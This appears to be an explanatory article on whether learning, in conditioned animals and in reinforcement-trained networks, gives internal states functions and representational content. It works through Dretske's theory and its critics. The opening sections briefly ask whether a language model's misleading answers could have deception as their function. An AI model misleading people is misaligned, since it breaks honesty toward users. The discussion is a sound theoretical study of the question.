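# Functions acquired through learning, in conditioned animals and in AI systems trained by reinforcement

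## What do "indicator", "function" and "reinforcement learning" mean here?

A function, as philosophers of biology use the word, is what a thing is for. The function of a heart is to pump blood and the function of a can opener is to open cans, and each keeps its function after it breaks. Since the 1970s philosophers have tried to work out where functions come from, and their usual answer is natural selection. Several have used their accounts of this to explain how a state of an animal's brain can be about something in the world, and can be wrong about it. Fred Dretske and others argued that an animal that learns from reward can also acquire new functions within its own lifetime. Engineers now train artificial neural networks with rewards too, and it is an open question whether those networks acquire functions in the same way.

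The question bears on deception because Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define a deceptive state as one whose function is to cause a misinformative state. People ordinarily take deceiving to involve an intention to give someone else a false belief, but Artiga and Paternotte point out that this leaves out many of the cases biologists study. For example, females of the firefly genus *Photuris* copy the flashes that females of another genus, *Photinus*, use to attract mates, and they eat the males that arrive. Biologists call this deception, yet it would be odd to credit a firefly with intentions about what the males believe. The misinformative state in this case is that of a male flying towards a mate that is not there. The definition includes a function because, without either a function or an intention, nothing would separate deception from ordinary error.

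That definition doesn't require a mind, so it could apply to a language model whose answers mislead people, whether or not the model intends anything. But the firefly's flash has its function because of natural selection. In past generations, females whose flashes drew in males ate better and left more offspring. No AI model has a history of that kind. However often a model's answers mislead people, misleading can be their function only if learning can also give things functions, or if the answers somehow get that function from the people who built the model.

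### Indication

Dretske built his account on a relation he called indication. Smoke indicates fire, and tree rings indicate growth. According to *Building Belief* (Stich, 1990), a commentary on Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior*, if C indicates F, then C would not have occurred unless F had. C is the indicator, such as a doorbell ringing, and F is the condition it indicates, such as someone being at the door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives Dretske's more exact version. F must actually be the case, and the probability of F given C must be one, as long as certain background conditions hold.

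Whether one thing indicates another depends on the surroundings. In Dretske's neighbourhood, a ringing doorbell indicated a visitor because only visitors ever pressed the button. Where animals regularly lean on doorbells, the same sound would not indicate a visitor. Similarly, an animal may rely on an internal state that indicates food in its own habitat but not a hundred miles away.

By this definition, indication cannot be false, because C indicates F only if F has occurred. Suppose a squirrel in the quiet neighbourhood lands on the doorbell button. The householder who goes to the door falsely believes that someone is there, but the ring did not indicate a visitor on that occasion. The belief is still a belief that someone is at the door, even though the doorstep is empty. Whatever turns an indicator into something more like a belief therefore has to add the possibility of being wrong.

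A single state can also indicate many things. A doorbell's ring indicates that there is a visitor, but also that the button is down and that current is flowing in the wire. Most indicators, including tree rings, indicate things without anyone or anything using them. Dretske used the notion of function to pick out one of the many things a state indicates and to allow for mistakes.

### Functions, malfunctions and history

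A heart pumps blood and makes a beating noise. The noise is useful to doctors, but nobody thinks that hearts are for making it. The selected-effects theory of function explains this difference in terms of past selection. Pumping blood kept animals alive to reproduce, which is part of the reason animals have hearts today. The noise did not contribute to this, so, as the chapter *Function and Teleology* puts it, there is no sense in which the heart "is there" because of the sounds it makes. A selected-effects function is a past effect of a trait that explains, through selection, why the trait is there now.

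A trait's effects can explain why it exists now if they are effects the trait had in the past. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, gives the example of zebra stripes, which deter biting flies. Biologists cite this effect to explain why zebras have stripes. Present stripes can't be caused by their own effects, but past stripes kept flies off, so striped zebras outbred stripeless ones, which is why there are striped zebras now. By the same reasoning, accidental benefits don't count as functions. Noses support glasses, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), but no one has a nose because noses supported glasses in the past.

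This reliance on the past also allows for malfunction. On Garson's account, whether a trait has a function depends only on its history, while its ability to perform the function depends on its present condition, so a trait can have a function it cannot perform. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives the examples of a diseased heart that cannot pump and a defective can opener that will not open a can "no matter how you force it". Both still have their functions, which is why it makes sense to call them defective. A trait can even keep its function when it usually fails. As Papineau (2016) observes in *Teleosemantics*, nearly every sperm cell dies without fertilizing an egg. Fertilizing eggs is still what sperm are for, because the occasional successes explain why males go on producing them.

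Some philosophers define function without reference to history. For Robert Cummins, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. Scientists do use the word this way, and the definition suits the question of how a system works. But it arguably makes producing rain a function of clouds, since they do so within the water cycle. It also implies that a heart that can no longer pump no longer has the function of pumping. Cummins accepts this second consequence, but anyone who wants functions to explain error cannot, because a part can't fail at a function it no longer has.

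The historical definition also has a drawback, which Millikan acknowledges. If scattered molecules came together by chance into an exact physical double of you, the organ in its chest would pump exactly as your heart does, but it would have no function because it has no history. Many people find this absurd. Millikan replies that she is offering a theory of what functions are, just as "water is H2O" is a theory of what water is, rather than describing how people use the word "function". She argues that an imaginary case that fools people's intuitions no more refutes her theory than fool's gold refutes chemistry. If she is right, two neural networks with exactly the same weights could have different functions, provided they acquired those weights in different ways. Inspecting a network's current state would therefore not settle what its parts are for.

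Theories of mental content try to explain what makes a state about one thing and not another. They account for error using the fact that a state can have a function without performing it. A state with the function of indicating F keeps that function even when it occurs without F, and in those cases it misrepresents.

Millikan distinguishes direct functions from derived ones. An item has a direct function if it is a copy of earlier items that did a certain thing and it exists partly because they did it. Hearts and instinctive behaviours are clear examples. An item has a derived function if it was produced by a mechanism that performs its own function by producing such items. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, illustrates the second kind with the dance by which a honeybee directs other bees to nectar. Bees evolved a dance-producing mechanism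 whose function is to send other bees to wherever the dancer found nectar. A particular dance may then have the derived function of sending bees southeast, even if no earlier bee ever performed that dance, so a derived function can be entirely new. Philosophers disagree about which of Millikan's two kinds, if either, covers the functions of learned behaviour.

### A rat, a lever and a network

Operant conditioning is learning in which the consequences of a behaviour change how often the animal repeats it. The standard apparatus is the Skinner box. In the version Stich describes, the box contains a lever and a light, and pressing the lever delivers food only while the light is on. A hungry rat exploring the box will eventually lean on the lever by accident, and if the light is on, it gets food. After enough of these episodes, the rat presses the lever as soon as the light comes on.

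From the start, the rat's visual system had some state that indicated the light, but this state had no connection with pressing levers. Now it causes the rat to press. Dretske proposes that the state has thereby acquired the function of indicating the light. The experimenter did not show the rat the right movement. The rat had to press the lever before any food came, and the food then made further presses more likely.

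Reinforcement learning in machines has the same outline. A neural network converts an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. During training, the network produces an output for each input it receives, and a program or another network gives that output a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that outputs with high rewards become more likely in response to similar inputs and those with low rewards become less likely. The cycle repeats, often millions of times. Researchers use the term "policy" for the rule, stored in the weights, that gives the probability of each output for each input.

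Supervised learning, the other common way of training a network, differs from reinforcement learning in the feedback the network gets after it responds. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the difference with two well-known systems of the 2010s. AlexNet sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it assigned each image a probability for every category; the algorithm then compared these probabilities with the correct label and changed the weights to make that label more probable. DQN learned by reinforcement to play Atari video games. Its input was the pixels on the screen, and its output was a joystick action. Its reward was the change in the score, and it was never given the correct action.

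A score gives much less information than a correct answer. Suppose a network replies "Sydney" when someone asks for the capital of Australia. In supervised learning, the training data contain the word "Canberra", and the update makes the network more likely to produce it. In reinforcement learning, the reply might earn a zero. That can make "Sydney" less likely next time, but it doesn't identify "Canberra" as the correct answer. The network has to produce "Canberra" on another attempt before a reward can strengthen that response, much as the rat had to press the lever.

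Games add a further difficulty, because an action can earn nothing at the time and still be the only route to a high score later. DQN handles this by keeping an estimate, written $Q(s, a)$, of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, the algorithm moves the estimate in the direction of an error term:

$R + \gamma Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$

$R$ is the reward just received, $Q(s', a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count somewhat less. If an action with an estimate of 2 earns nothing but leads to a situation where the best available action has an estimate of 10, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the error is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7. The estimate goes up even though the action itself brought no reward. Over many games, these updates raise the estimates for earlier and earlier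 actions in the sequence that led to a high score. Butlin highlights this feature because it depends on the system's outputs affecting its later inputs, as a player's moves change what is on the screen. By contrast, AlexNet's labels did not affect which picture came next.

Developers of current language models use both kinds of training. In the first stage, pre-training, the network learns to predict the next words in a huge body of text. Pre-training resembles supervised learning in that the text itself contains the right continuation. It yields what *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) calls a base model, which completes text but does not follow instructions. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers before they use reinforcement learning. Some of the rewards are based on human judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a procedure in which human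 annotators rank outputs, developers train a second network (the reward model) on the rankings, and its scores serve as rewards for the language model. Another AI model can compare the answers instead of the annotators. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often supply the reward, and *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) credits such checks with substantial gains in both. The same paper names diplomacy and moral philosophy among the fields that have no easy, objective check, so the reward there has to depend on how good an answer seems to a person or another model.

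## How does conditioning turn an indicator into a representation, according to Dretske?

Dretske wrote *Explaining Behavior* (1988) to show how people's beliefs can affect what they do. Assuming beliefs are brain states, he needed to find brain states that control movement because of what they are about and that can be false. He argued that ordinary learning from reward produces such states, even in fairly simple animals.

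### The bird and the red pellets

Butlin illustrates the account with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Before it learns, the bird's visual system already enters a state, C, when a red pellet is in view (F). C indicates a red pellet but has no special connection with pecking. As the bird explores, it pecks (M) at many things, and sometimes it eats a red pellet. The pellet tastes good, so M is rewarded when a pellet is in front of the bird, which is also when C occurs. A causal connection therefore forms between C and M, and after enough pellets, C makes the bird peck.

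Dretske calls this recruitment. Learning has recruited C as a cause of M because C indicates F. If C had come and gone at random, pecking during C would have brought food no more often than pecking at other times, and C would not have come to cause pecking. Dretske holds that once C causes M for this reason, C has the function of indicating F. It now represents a red pellet, and he counts it as a belief, or at least a primitive version of one.

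In *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, Lockery and Stich (1989) explain recruitment by comparing it to building a thermostat. An engineer connects a metal strip to the furnace because the strip's curvature indicates the temperature, and this gives the strip the function of indicating the temperature. But the strip gets its function from the engineer's beliefs and plans, and Dretske is trying to explain beliefs. In conditioning, learning connects an indicator to a movement because of what it indicates, without anyone having to plan the connection.

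Butlin reduces the account to three conditions, which an output has to meet if Dretske is to count it as an action. In the letters used here, they are:

1. Internal states of type C are correlated with F.
2. The system learns to produce M when it is in C.
3. It learns this partly because C is correlated with F.

The third condition rules out connections that form by luck. For example, an experimenter might drop food into a bird's cage at random times. Several times, the food happens to arrive while the bird is turning in a circle and looking at a blue tile, and the bird starts turning in circles whenever it sees the tile. It has an internal state correlated with the tile, and it has learned to turn when in that state. But the tile had nothing to do with the food, so the correlation does not explain why the bird learned to turn. In the Skinner box, the food does depend on the light. Lockery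 and Stich point out that this dependence is why the state that indicates the light, and none of the rat's other indicators, gains control of lever pressing.

None of the three conditions requires reward. Butlin argues that AlexNet, an image classifier trained on correct labels, meets all of them. For example, some pattern of activity in the network is correlated with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, training tends to preserve weights that let the pattern produce the output "panda". Butlin doesn't think AlexNet is an agent, so he concludes that agency requires more than Dretske's conditions. But if those conditions are enough for a state to acquire a function, networks can acquire functions from supervised learning as well as from rewards. Dretske doubted that anything artificial could be genuinely intelligent.

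The account also assumes that brains contain identifiable Cs and Ms for learning to connect. Lockery and Stich compared this assumption with the neurobiology of the 1980s. Recordings had shown that activity in the parts of the nervous system that handle vision and touch varies with what the animal sees and feels. Experimenters could also produce twitches, scratches and blinks by stimulating particular regions of the brain and spinal cord. Neurobiologists knew much less about how operant conditioning connects the sensory activity to the movements. They knew more about classical conditioning, the kind Pavlov studied, in which food follows a signal such as a bell regardless of what the animal does. Lockery and Stich judged that Dretske's sketch fitted the emerging details quite well, even though he had greatly simplified the process.

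### Triggering and structuring causes

When the bird pecks, nerve impulses make its muscles contract. A complete description of those impulses and muscles would seem to explain the peck without mentioning what any brain state is about. Whether C indicates red pellets depends on how C relates to things outside the bird, but the muscles respond only to the impulses that reach them. Dretske took this worry seriously, and *It Is What You Think* quotes a 1990 remark in which he illustrates it with a brick that breaks a window. The brick may have been made in Hoboken, but that has nothing to do with why the window broke. Perhaps the content of a belief is equally irrelevant to what the belief causes.

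Dretske starts with an account of behaviour. If someone lifts a rat's paw, the paw moves, but the rat has not done anything. The movement is the rat's behaviour only if something inside the rat causes it. Dretske therefore identifies behaviour with the whole process of an internal state, C, causing a movement, M. Explaining behaviour means explaining why C causes M, not only why M occurred.

Lockery and Stich show with an example that this question can be taken in two ways. Suppose you are at a friend's house on a warm day, and the garage door opens by itself. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit that started the door's motor. That explains what triggered the door, but you would probably still want to know why anyone connected the thermostat to it. Perhaps your friend found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in hot weather, or did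 it as a joke.

The rise in temperature is the triggering cause of the door's opening, and whatever led your friend to connect the thermostat to the door is the structuring cause. A triggering cause sets off a movement now, and a structuring cause explains why that trigger produces that movement rather than another. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

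In the bird's case, the sight of a pellet triggers the peck. The structuring cause dates from when the bird was learning, and it includes the fact that C indicated red pellets. This is how Dretske gives content a role in explaining behavior. A neuroscientist can explain how C leads to M today, and a psychologist can explain why C came to be connected to M. These are different questions, so neither explanation makes the other unnecessary.

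Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, replies that the same competition arises at an earlier time. A neuroscientist could also describe, in purely physical terms, how the connection between C and M grew. This is true, but a history confined to the bird's brain would show only that C kept occurring just before the taste of food, not why C did so when most of the bird's other internal states did not. C did so because it indicated red pellets, and red pellets were food.

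### Reward and desire

The red pellets reinforced pecking only because the bird was disposed to find them rewarding. Dretske builds his account of desire on this fact. Let R be the result that M produces, such as the taste of food. According to Ludwig's summary, Dretske identifies a pure desire for R with a tendency to develop a connection between an indicator and M if M leads to R when that indicator is present. A bird without this tendency could peck at pellets indefinitely without learning to seek them out.

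Belief and desire therefore both help to explain why C causes M. C took control of pecking because it indicated pellets, and because the bird was built so that getting food would strengthen whatever had led to it. Dretske means this to match the way people explain each other's actions. In Lockery and Stich's example, Fred walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes that he can get one there.

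Ludwig doubts that the match is close enough, because a belief usually has no single movement that goes with it. If you believe that someone has insulted you, you may insult them back, hit them, plan your revenge or do nothing, depending on your temperament and your other beliefs and desires. You may also react differently next week. On Dretske's account, what C indicated explains why C causes M, the movement that learning connected it to, so it would not explain some quite different movement that C causes later. Dretske could say that learning recruits C for a flexible role, in which its effects depend on the animal's other states. Ludwig replies that simple reinforcement is then no longer a model of how recruitment works, and that it is unclear what could replace it. The objection is serious for human beliefs but has less force against the bird, which responds to red pellets in more or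 less one way. Lockery and Stich likewise find the whole theory a poor model of human thought, but think its notion of representation could be useful in animal psychology.

### How a recruited state can be wrong

Dretske uses function to explain how a representation can be wrong, since indication cannot be false. One of his examples, which Stich retells, concerns monarch butterflies. Monarchs store a noxious substance from the plants they feed on, and a bird that eats one quickly learns to avoid them. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but, in the example, are perfectly good to eat. Suppose that a bird learns to avoid monarchs in a place without viceroys, where its internal state C occurs only when a monarch is in view. Learning recruits C as a cause of avoidance because C indicates monarchs, and this gives C the function of indicating them.

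Later the bird flies to a region where viceroys live, and it sees one. C occurs, and the bird passes up a good meal. In these surroundings C no longer indicates monarchs, because viceroys set it off too. But C keeps the function it acquired earlier, just as a diseased heart keeps the function of pumping, so it misrepresents the viceroy as a monarch.

If the bird had grown up among both species, it could have avoided the same viceroy without making a mistake. If it could not tell the two apart by sight, its C would have indicated only that a monarch or a viceroy was there, which is true when the bird meets a viceroy. So two birds with identical brains could react identically to the same butterfly, but only one would be in error, because they had learned in different places. Stich argues that for birds whose home lies between the two regions, there may be no answer to which of these C represents.

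This kind of error can occur without a change of surroundings. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, describes a cat, Zoey, who as a kitten found food whenever she went to her dish after hearing food being poured. Learning turned the state that registered this sound into what Richardson calls a switch for behaviour, and Zoey now comes running when she hears the sound. If someone pours out marbles and the noise sets off the same state, she has misheard.

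Dretske had earlier explained error differently, in his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the example of a child learning what a bird is. Adults show the child birds and other things and give feedback on the child's answers. Eventually, a structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child then sees an airplane and says "bird", the same structure has occurred again, but it misrepresents the airplane because it developed to carry information about birds. On this proposal, a period of learning fixes the content of a state, and anything else that sets the state off afterwards produces an error.

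The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected to this proposal in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that one of his objections was that there is no principled way to say when learning has ended. Children use a new word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time, and perhaps people never stop learning what their words apply to. Without a definite end to learning, it is arbitrary which uses help fix the content and which count as mistakes.

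Fodor also argued that a definite end to learning would not solve the problem. Suppose a child finishes learning to recognise dogs and a moment later takes a fox for a dog. If the fox had appeared just before the lessons ended, it would have set off the same state. So one could just as well say that the state had come to mean "dog or fox", in which case the child has made no mistake. Dretske could not settle the matter by appealing to the teacher's intention to teach the child about dogs, because that intention is itself about dogs, and he wanted to explain how any state can be about anything without taking that for granted.

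The 1988 account doesn't need a definite end to the learning period. What C has the function of indicating depends on what explains its connection to M, and only events that actually took place can help to explain that connection. The first butterfly-hunting bird never met a viceroy while it was learning, so viceroys had no part in forming the connection. The same could be said of a fox that might have walked past the child but did not.

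This is an improvement, but it does not fully answer Fodor's objections, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents both of Dretske's books as versions of the approach that Fodor criticised. Indication depends partly on what would have happened in other circumstances, so C indicated dogs only if it would not have occurred without a dog. That depends on whether the foxes in the nearby woods count as part of the child's surroundings. Animals also keep learning. If the bird in the new region eats a few viceroys and starts to hunt butterflies again, the old connection will weaken or change. At some point C may lose its old function or acquire a new one, but Dretske's account does not determine when this happens.

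### Does it have to be learning?

Daniel Dennett discussed Dretske's theory in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991). Butlin reports that one of Dennett's main criticisms is that it is unclear why Dretske insists on learning, since evolution or a designer can also arrange for an internal state to match some condition in the world and to cause behaviour that suits it. For example, a moth might dive when it hears a bat, and have done so since it first flew. The moth has an internal state that indicates bats and causes diving. It inherited this arrangement because the same state indicated bats in its ancestors, and the ancestors that dived were more likely to survive.

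One reply is that without the learning requirement, too many things would count as agents. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating. The flowers of the scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discusses, change colour at the height of summer, so the plant must contain some state that correlates with the season and causes the change. Few people would say that thought governs either of them. Butlin calls this reply simple but unsatisfying. It gives a reason for wanting to exclude plants and thermostats but does not identify what they lack.

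Butlin suggests that systems that do not learn may lack autonomy, in a sense he takes from a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. A system is autonomous in this sense if its behaviour is to some degree independent of its designers' knowledge, or of the information that shaped its initial form. The bird that has learned to eat red pellets relies on a fact about pellets that it did not inherit, whereas the thermostat relies entirely on what the engineer knew. Butlin grants that a full defence of the learning requirement would need more than this.

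The idea of a structuring cause offers a further answer. The moth's state caused diving from the start, so nothing it indicated during the moth's life helped to set up the connection. The past successes of other moths explain why moths of this kind exist. In the bird, however, what C indicated during training explains why C now makes that bird peck. Dretske wanted the content of an individual's states to explain that individual's behaviour, and learning fits that aim better than inheritance. The contrast will not persuade someone who thinks natural selection also explains why each particular moth has the connections it has.

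Dennett's criticism is a smaller problem for Dretske's claim about functions than for his claim about belief and action. Dretske accepted that designers can give a state the function of indicating something, as the engineer does with the strip in the thermostat, and he called the result a representation. He reserved belief and action for systems that learn. Even if Dennett is right that belief and action don't require learning, learning can still be one of several ways for a state to acquire a function.

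### Is it really meaning that explains behaviour?

Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, reject a more central part of the theory, arguing that the structuring causes of behaviour are not facts about meaning.

One of their reasons concerns the order of events, which Ludwig had used against Dretske in 1993. C has the function of indicating red pellets only after learning has made it a cause of pecking. By then the connection between C and M already exists, so C's function cannot have brought it about. The connection came about because C indicated red pellets while the bird was learning. Hofmann and Schulte call this earlier kind of fact an information fact. Information facts help make it true that C means something, but they are distinct from the fact that C means it, and Hofmann and Schulte think they are better candidates for structuring causes. They add that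 Dretske could treat meanings as structuring causes only by dividing meanings up far more finely than seems plausible.

Ludwig also presents the difficulty as a problem of logic. By Dretske's definition, "C represents F" amounts to "C causes some movement because C indicated F". Suppose we now explain the bird's pecking by saying that C causes M because C represents F. Substituting the definition, we get:

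C causes M because (C causes some movement because C indicated F).

The condition in brackets is that a connection between C and some movement has a certain explanation. But the connection exists simply because C indicated F, not because the connection has that explanation. Dretske could avoid the problem by shortening the definition, so that C represents F whenever C indicated F in the past. But nearly everything that has existed for any length of time has indicated something, so nearly everything would then be a representation.

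Dretske answered Ludwig at a conference in 1991. He said that when we explain behaviour by citing what a state represents, we refer indirectly to the facts that caused the behaviour. Ludwig was not satisfied, because if the past indication did all the causing, we might as well cite it directly. Yet people often cite functions in this indirect way. Saying that animals have hearts in order to pump blood is a short way of referring to what hearts did for earlier animals. If content works similarly, Dretske has shown less than he hoped to about how beliefs cause actions, but his account of how C acquires a function can still be right, because it requires only that C's past indication of F explains why C now causes M.

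Hofmann and Schulte finally challenge this requirement too. They argue that the real structuring causes are facts of co-instantiation, meaning that C and F were present together, rather than information facts. Learning does seem to work this way. Each time the bird ate a pellet, the connection grew stronger because C, the peck and the food occurred together on that occasion. It made no difference to the bird's brain whether C and the pellet were together because of a dependable regularity or by chance. The bird with the blue tile formed its connection by the same mechanism, from only a few coincidences.

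A defender of Dretske can reply that coincidences rarely last. A few chance pairings may be enough to start a bird turning in circles, but the pellet-eating bird found food hundreds of times when it pecked during C. That would have been very unlikely if C had not indicated pellets. The individual pairings built the connection, and the fact that C indicated pellets explains why there were so many of them.

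## What does a recruited state represent, and when is it in error?

On Dretske's account, a recruited state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The examples so far have assumed that the bird's state represents red pellets and the rat's represents the light. But C indicates many things at once, and whether C is in error can depend on which of them it represents. Suppose someone throws the bird a red bead, and the bird pecks at it. The bird has made a mistake if its state represents red pellets, but not if the state represents small red things. Stich doubts that Dretske's two notions, indication and function, can settle questions like this.

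### The rat and the dog

Stich's version of the Skinner box has two switches. When the experimenter closes the first, the light comes on and the second switch closes, which connects the lever to the food dispenser. The rat's state, C, indicates that the light is on. It also indicates that the experimenter is in the lab, that the city's power grid is working, that both switches are closed, that pressing the lever will produce Rat Chow, and that pressing it will produce food. Stich is willing to say that C does not have the function of indicating anything about the power grid, but he has no idea how to choose among some of the other conditions. He complains that Dretske relies on an intuitive grasp of "function" without analysing it.

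We can't say how often the rat is wrong until we know what C represents. Suppose the dispenser is empty one morning, but the light comes on as usual. If C represents that the light is on, it is accurate and the rat is merely unlucky, but if C represents that pressing the lever will bring food, it is false. Now suppose the experimenter has filled the dispenser with sunflower seeds. C is false if it represents that Rat Chow is available, but true if it represents that food is.

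Stich's second example is meant to show that the problem also arises outside laboratories. Fido is a dog whose owner, Clyde, is usually kind but beats him when drunk. Clyde also fumbles with the door lock when drunk, and Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. Fido's internal state indicates a certain sound, but also that Clyde is fumbling with the lock, that he is drunk, that he is in a nasty mood, and that Fido will get a beating unless he hides. If Clyde comes home sober and fumbles because his arms are full of shopping, Fido will hide. He is wrong if his state represents that Clyde is drunk, but not if it represents that Clyde is fumbling with the lock.

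Dretske's rule for choosing is that C represents the condition whose indication explains why C causes M. Lockery and Stich apply this rule to a bird that has eaten several foul-tasting monarch butterflies, a harmless viceroy or two, and one monarch that contained no noxious substance. Only the foul-tasting monarchs taught the bird to avoid butterflies. So the rule implies that C represents noxious monarchs, and that the bird is in error whenever it avoids a harmless one.

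Lockery and Stich object to Dretske's rule. They compare the bird to a rat that keeps pressing when a light is on, though only some of those presses earn food. The rule implies that C represents only the flashes on which a press earned food. But the rat cannot tell those flashes from the others, and it seems more natural to say that it has learned about the light. However, the bird can't tell viceroys from monarchs either. If C represents everything the animal cannot tell apart, it represents everything that triggers it and is never in error.

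### How reliable does an indicator have to be?

Stich's other problem concerns indication itself. He imagines a species of bird that lives across a whole state. Monarchs live everywhere in the state, but viceroys are common at one end and become gradually rarer toward the other, where there are none. Somewhere between the end without viceroys and the end where they are common, C stops indicating monarchs and indicates only that a monarch or a viceroy is present, but Stich sees no principled way to decide where. When a bird in the middle of the state avoids a very rare viceroy, it may be mistaking the viceroy for a monarch, or it may be correctly representing it as a monarch or a viceroy.

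Dretske replied in the same journal issue that an indicator must be perfectly reliable, which fits his strict definition, where the probability of F given C is one. This answers Stich's question, but very few things would then count as indicators. If a storm blew a single viceroy across the state, C would no longer indicate monarchs there. Dretske could say that the storm disturbed the background conditions his definition assumes, but he would then have to explain which events count as disturbances, which is no easier than deciding how many viceroys are too many.

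An internal state can also be useful without being perfectly reliable. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails to produce representation, though he thinks the failure points towards a better theory. A state can serve its function while correlating only weakly with what it detects. For example, Shea (2018) observes in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that an animal may do well to act on a very weak sign of a predator, because being eaten is so harmful.

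Suppose that one rustle in twenty comes from a fox, that a rabbit uses 1 unit of energy to run away, and that staying put when there is a fox is as bad for it as losing 100 units. A rabbit that always runs loses 1 unit per rustle, while one that always stays loses the equivalent of 5 on average. Selection will therefore favour rabbits with an internal state that responds to rustles and makes them run, and they have this state because of foxes. But in 19 cases out of 20, the state occurs when there is no fox, so it does not indicate foxes in Dretske's sense.

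Shea uses a weaker relation. In the letters used here, C carries information about F if

$P(F \mid C) \neq P(F)$

In other words, F is more likely, or less likely, when C occurs than it is in general. If a fox is nearby at only one moment in a thousand, a rustle raises the probability of a fox from 0.001 to 0.05, which is still low but fifty times higher. Shea adds that an animal can exploit a correlation only if the correlation holds for the same underlying reason in new cases as in old ones. Suppose meat of a certain shade of green makes people ill because of a bacterium, and leaves of the same shade happen to contain a toxin. Someone who avoids the leaves because of what they learned from the meat will be right only by accident.

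On this looser definition, C can carry information about monarchs even where it sometimes responds to viceroys, so it no longer matters exactly where in the state C stops indicating monarchs. But C carries information about more things than it strictly indicates, so there are more candidates for what it represents, and something else must determine which one it represents.

### Content as what the behaviour needs

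Philosophers usually test their proposals on the frog, which snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In the wild, these things are often flies. If a frog snaps at a black pellet that an experimenter flicks past it, has the frog made a mistake?

Millikan answers by looking at how the frog uses its internal state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she treats every representation as a message from a producer to a consumer. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the set of motor mechanisms that catch prey, whose function is to feed the frog. The content of the message is the condition that must hold for these mechanisms to feed the frog in the way they fed past frogs, which is why frogs still have them. Here, the condition is that there is food in front of the frog. The pellet is not food, so the frog's state is false.

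On this account, a signal doesn't have to be reliable to represent something. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive for cover. The splash means danger because diving in response to it helped their ancestors when there was danger. It can mean this even if many splashes are false alarms, as long as enough past splashes accompanied real danger.

Papineau also ties content to the behaviour of the consumer. A monkey's alarm call, for instance, gets its meaning from how the monkeys that hear it respond. For creatures with beliefs and desires, he starts with desires. A desire is for the result that led past selection or learning to favour it, and a belief is true under the condition that guarantees that acting on it will satisfy the desire. If you want food and go to the fridge, the belief you are acting on is that the fridge contains food. In Stich's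 cases, this approach suggests that the rat represents that pressing the lever will bring food, and so is wrong when the dispenser is empty. It also suggests that Fido represents something like the threat of a beating, and so is wrong on the evening of the shopping.

One objection is that success depends on too many things. A fly does the frog little good if it is infected or if a crow is nearby, which suggests that the frog's state means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the state could mean this only if the frog's visual system picked up signs of infection and of crows, which it does not. This limit is sensible, but it makes the content depend partly on what the producer can detect. The frog's visual system doesn't detect nutritional value either, so Millikan needs to explain why the state can represent food.

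Paul Pietroski raised a related objection using imaginary creatures called kimus. They were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an internal state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. As a result, they avoid the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. The state helps kimus only by keeping them away from snorfs, so Millikan's theory implies that it means "no snorfs this way". Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorfs, the kimus would walk up to it. Pietroski thinks the state obviously represents red. Millikan accepts what her theory implies and argues that a state need not represent what causes it.

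### Content as what the detector responds to

Karen Neander thinks that sensory states do represent their causes, or at least their normal causes. On her theory, a sensory state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It has never responded to nutritional value, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. The frog's state therefore means that something small, dark and moving is present, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has not misperceived anything. Similarly, the kimus' sensory state represents red. Mistakes are still possible on this theory, since frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

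The fly affects the frog only through the light it reflects, so Neander has to explain why the frog represents an object rather than a pattern of light. She answers that frogs evolved to respond to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

Dretske worried about a similar problem in 1986. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If you hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. But one could equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do correctly when the field comes from a bar magnet.

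Dretske's solution at the time was to require learning. An animal that can keep learning new signs of food, such as a smell, a sound or a light, has no fixed list of signs that its state could represent instead of food. Philosophers still dispute whether this works, and by 1988 Dretske seems to have stopped treating learning as a general requirement for content.

Neander intended her theory only for perception, and it is harder to apply to anticipation. A thought about tomorrow can't be caused by tomorrow, and the rat's C can't be caused by the food, which arrives after C occurs. Neander's approach would suggest that C represents the light, or some visible feature of it. Her approach and Papineau's therefore give Stich equally clear answers, but the answers conflict.

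### Correlations that explain success at a task

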